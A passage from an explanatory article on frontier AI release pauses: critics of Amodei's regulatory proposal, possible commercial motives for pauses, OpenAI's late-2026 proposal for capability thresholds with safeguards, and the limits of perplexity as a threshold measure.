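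Some critics distrust the proposed remedy more than its aim. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's plan gives too much power to an unchecked regulator. He added that rules only the largest developers can afford to follow would protect them from competition. Siegler mentions cynical explanations for the pauses, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before a share offering. Developers could have these motives alongside real safety concerns, and the release dates can't show which led to the pauses.

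OpenAI's position has moved towards the critics of its earlier schedule. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it said that its new safety requirements slow the pace of releases, and it judged the delay worthwhile. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The case for small steps depends on a willingness to stop, which this requirement would supply.

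Choosing a threshold is difficult. OpenAI suggests relying mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from using more computing power per question. A model could become far better at finding security flaws without predicting text much better, so perplexity alone could miss the kind of change that took OpenAI from High to Critical in seven months.
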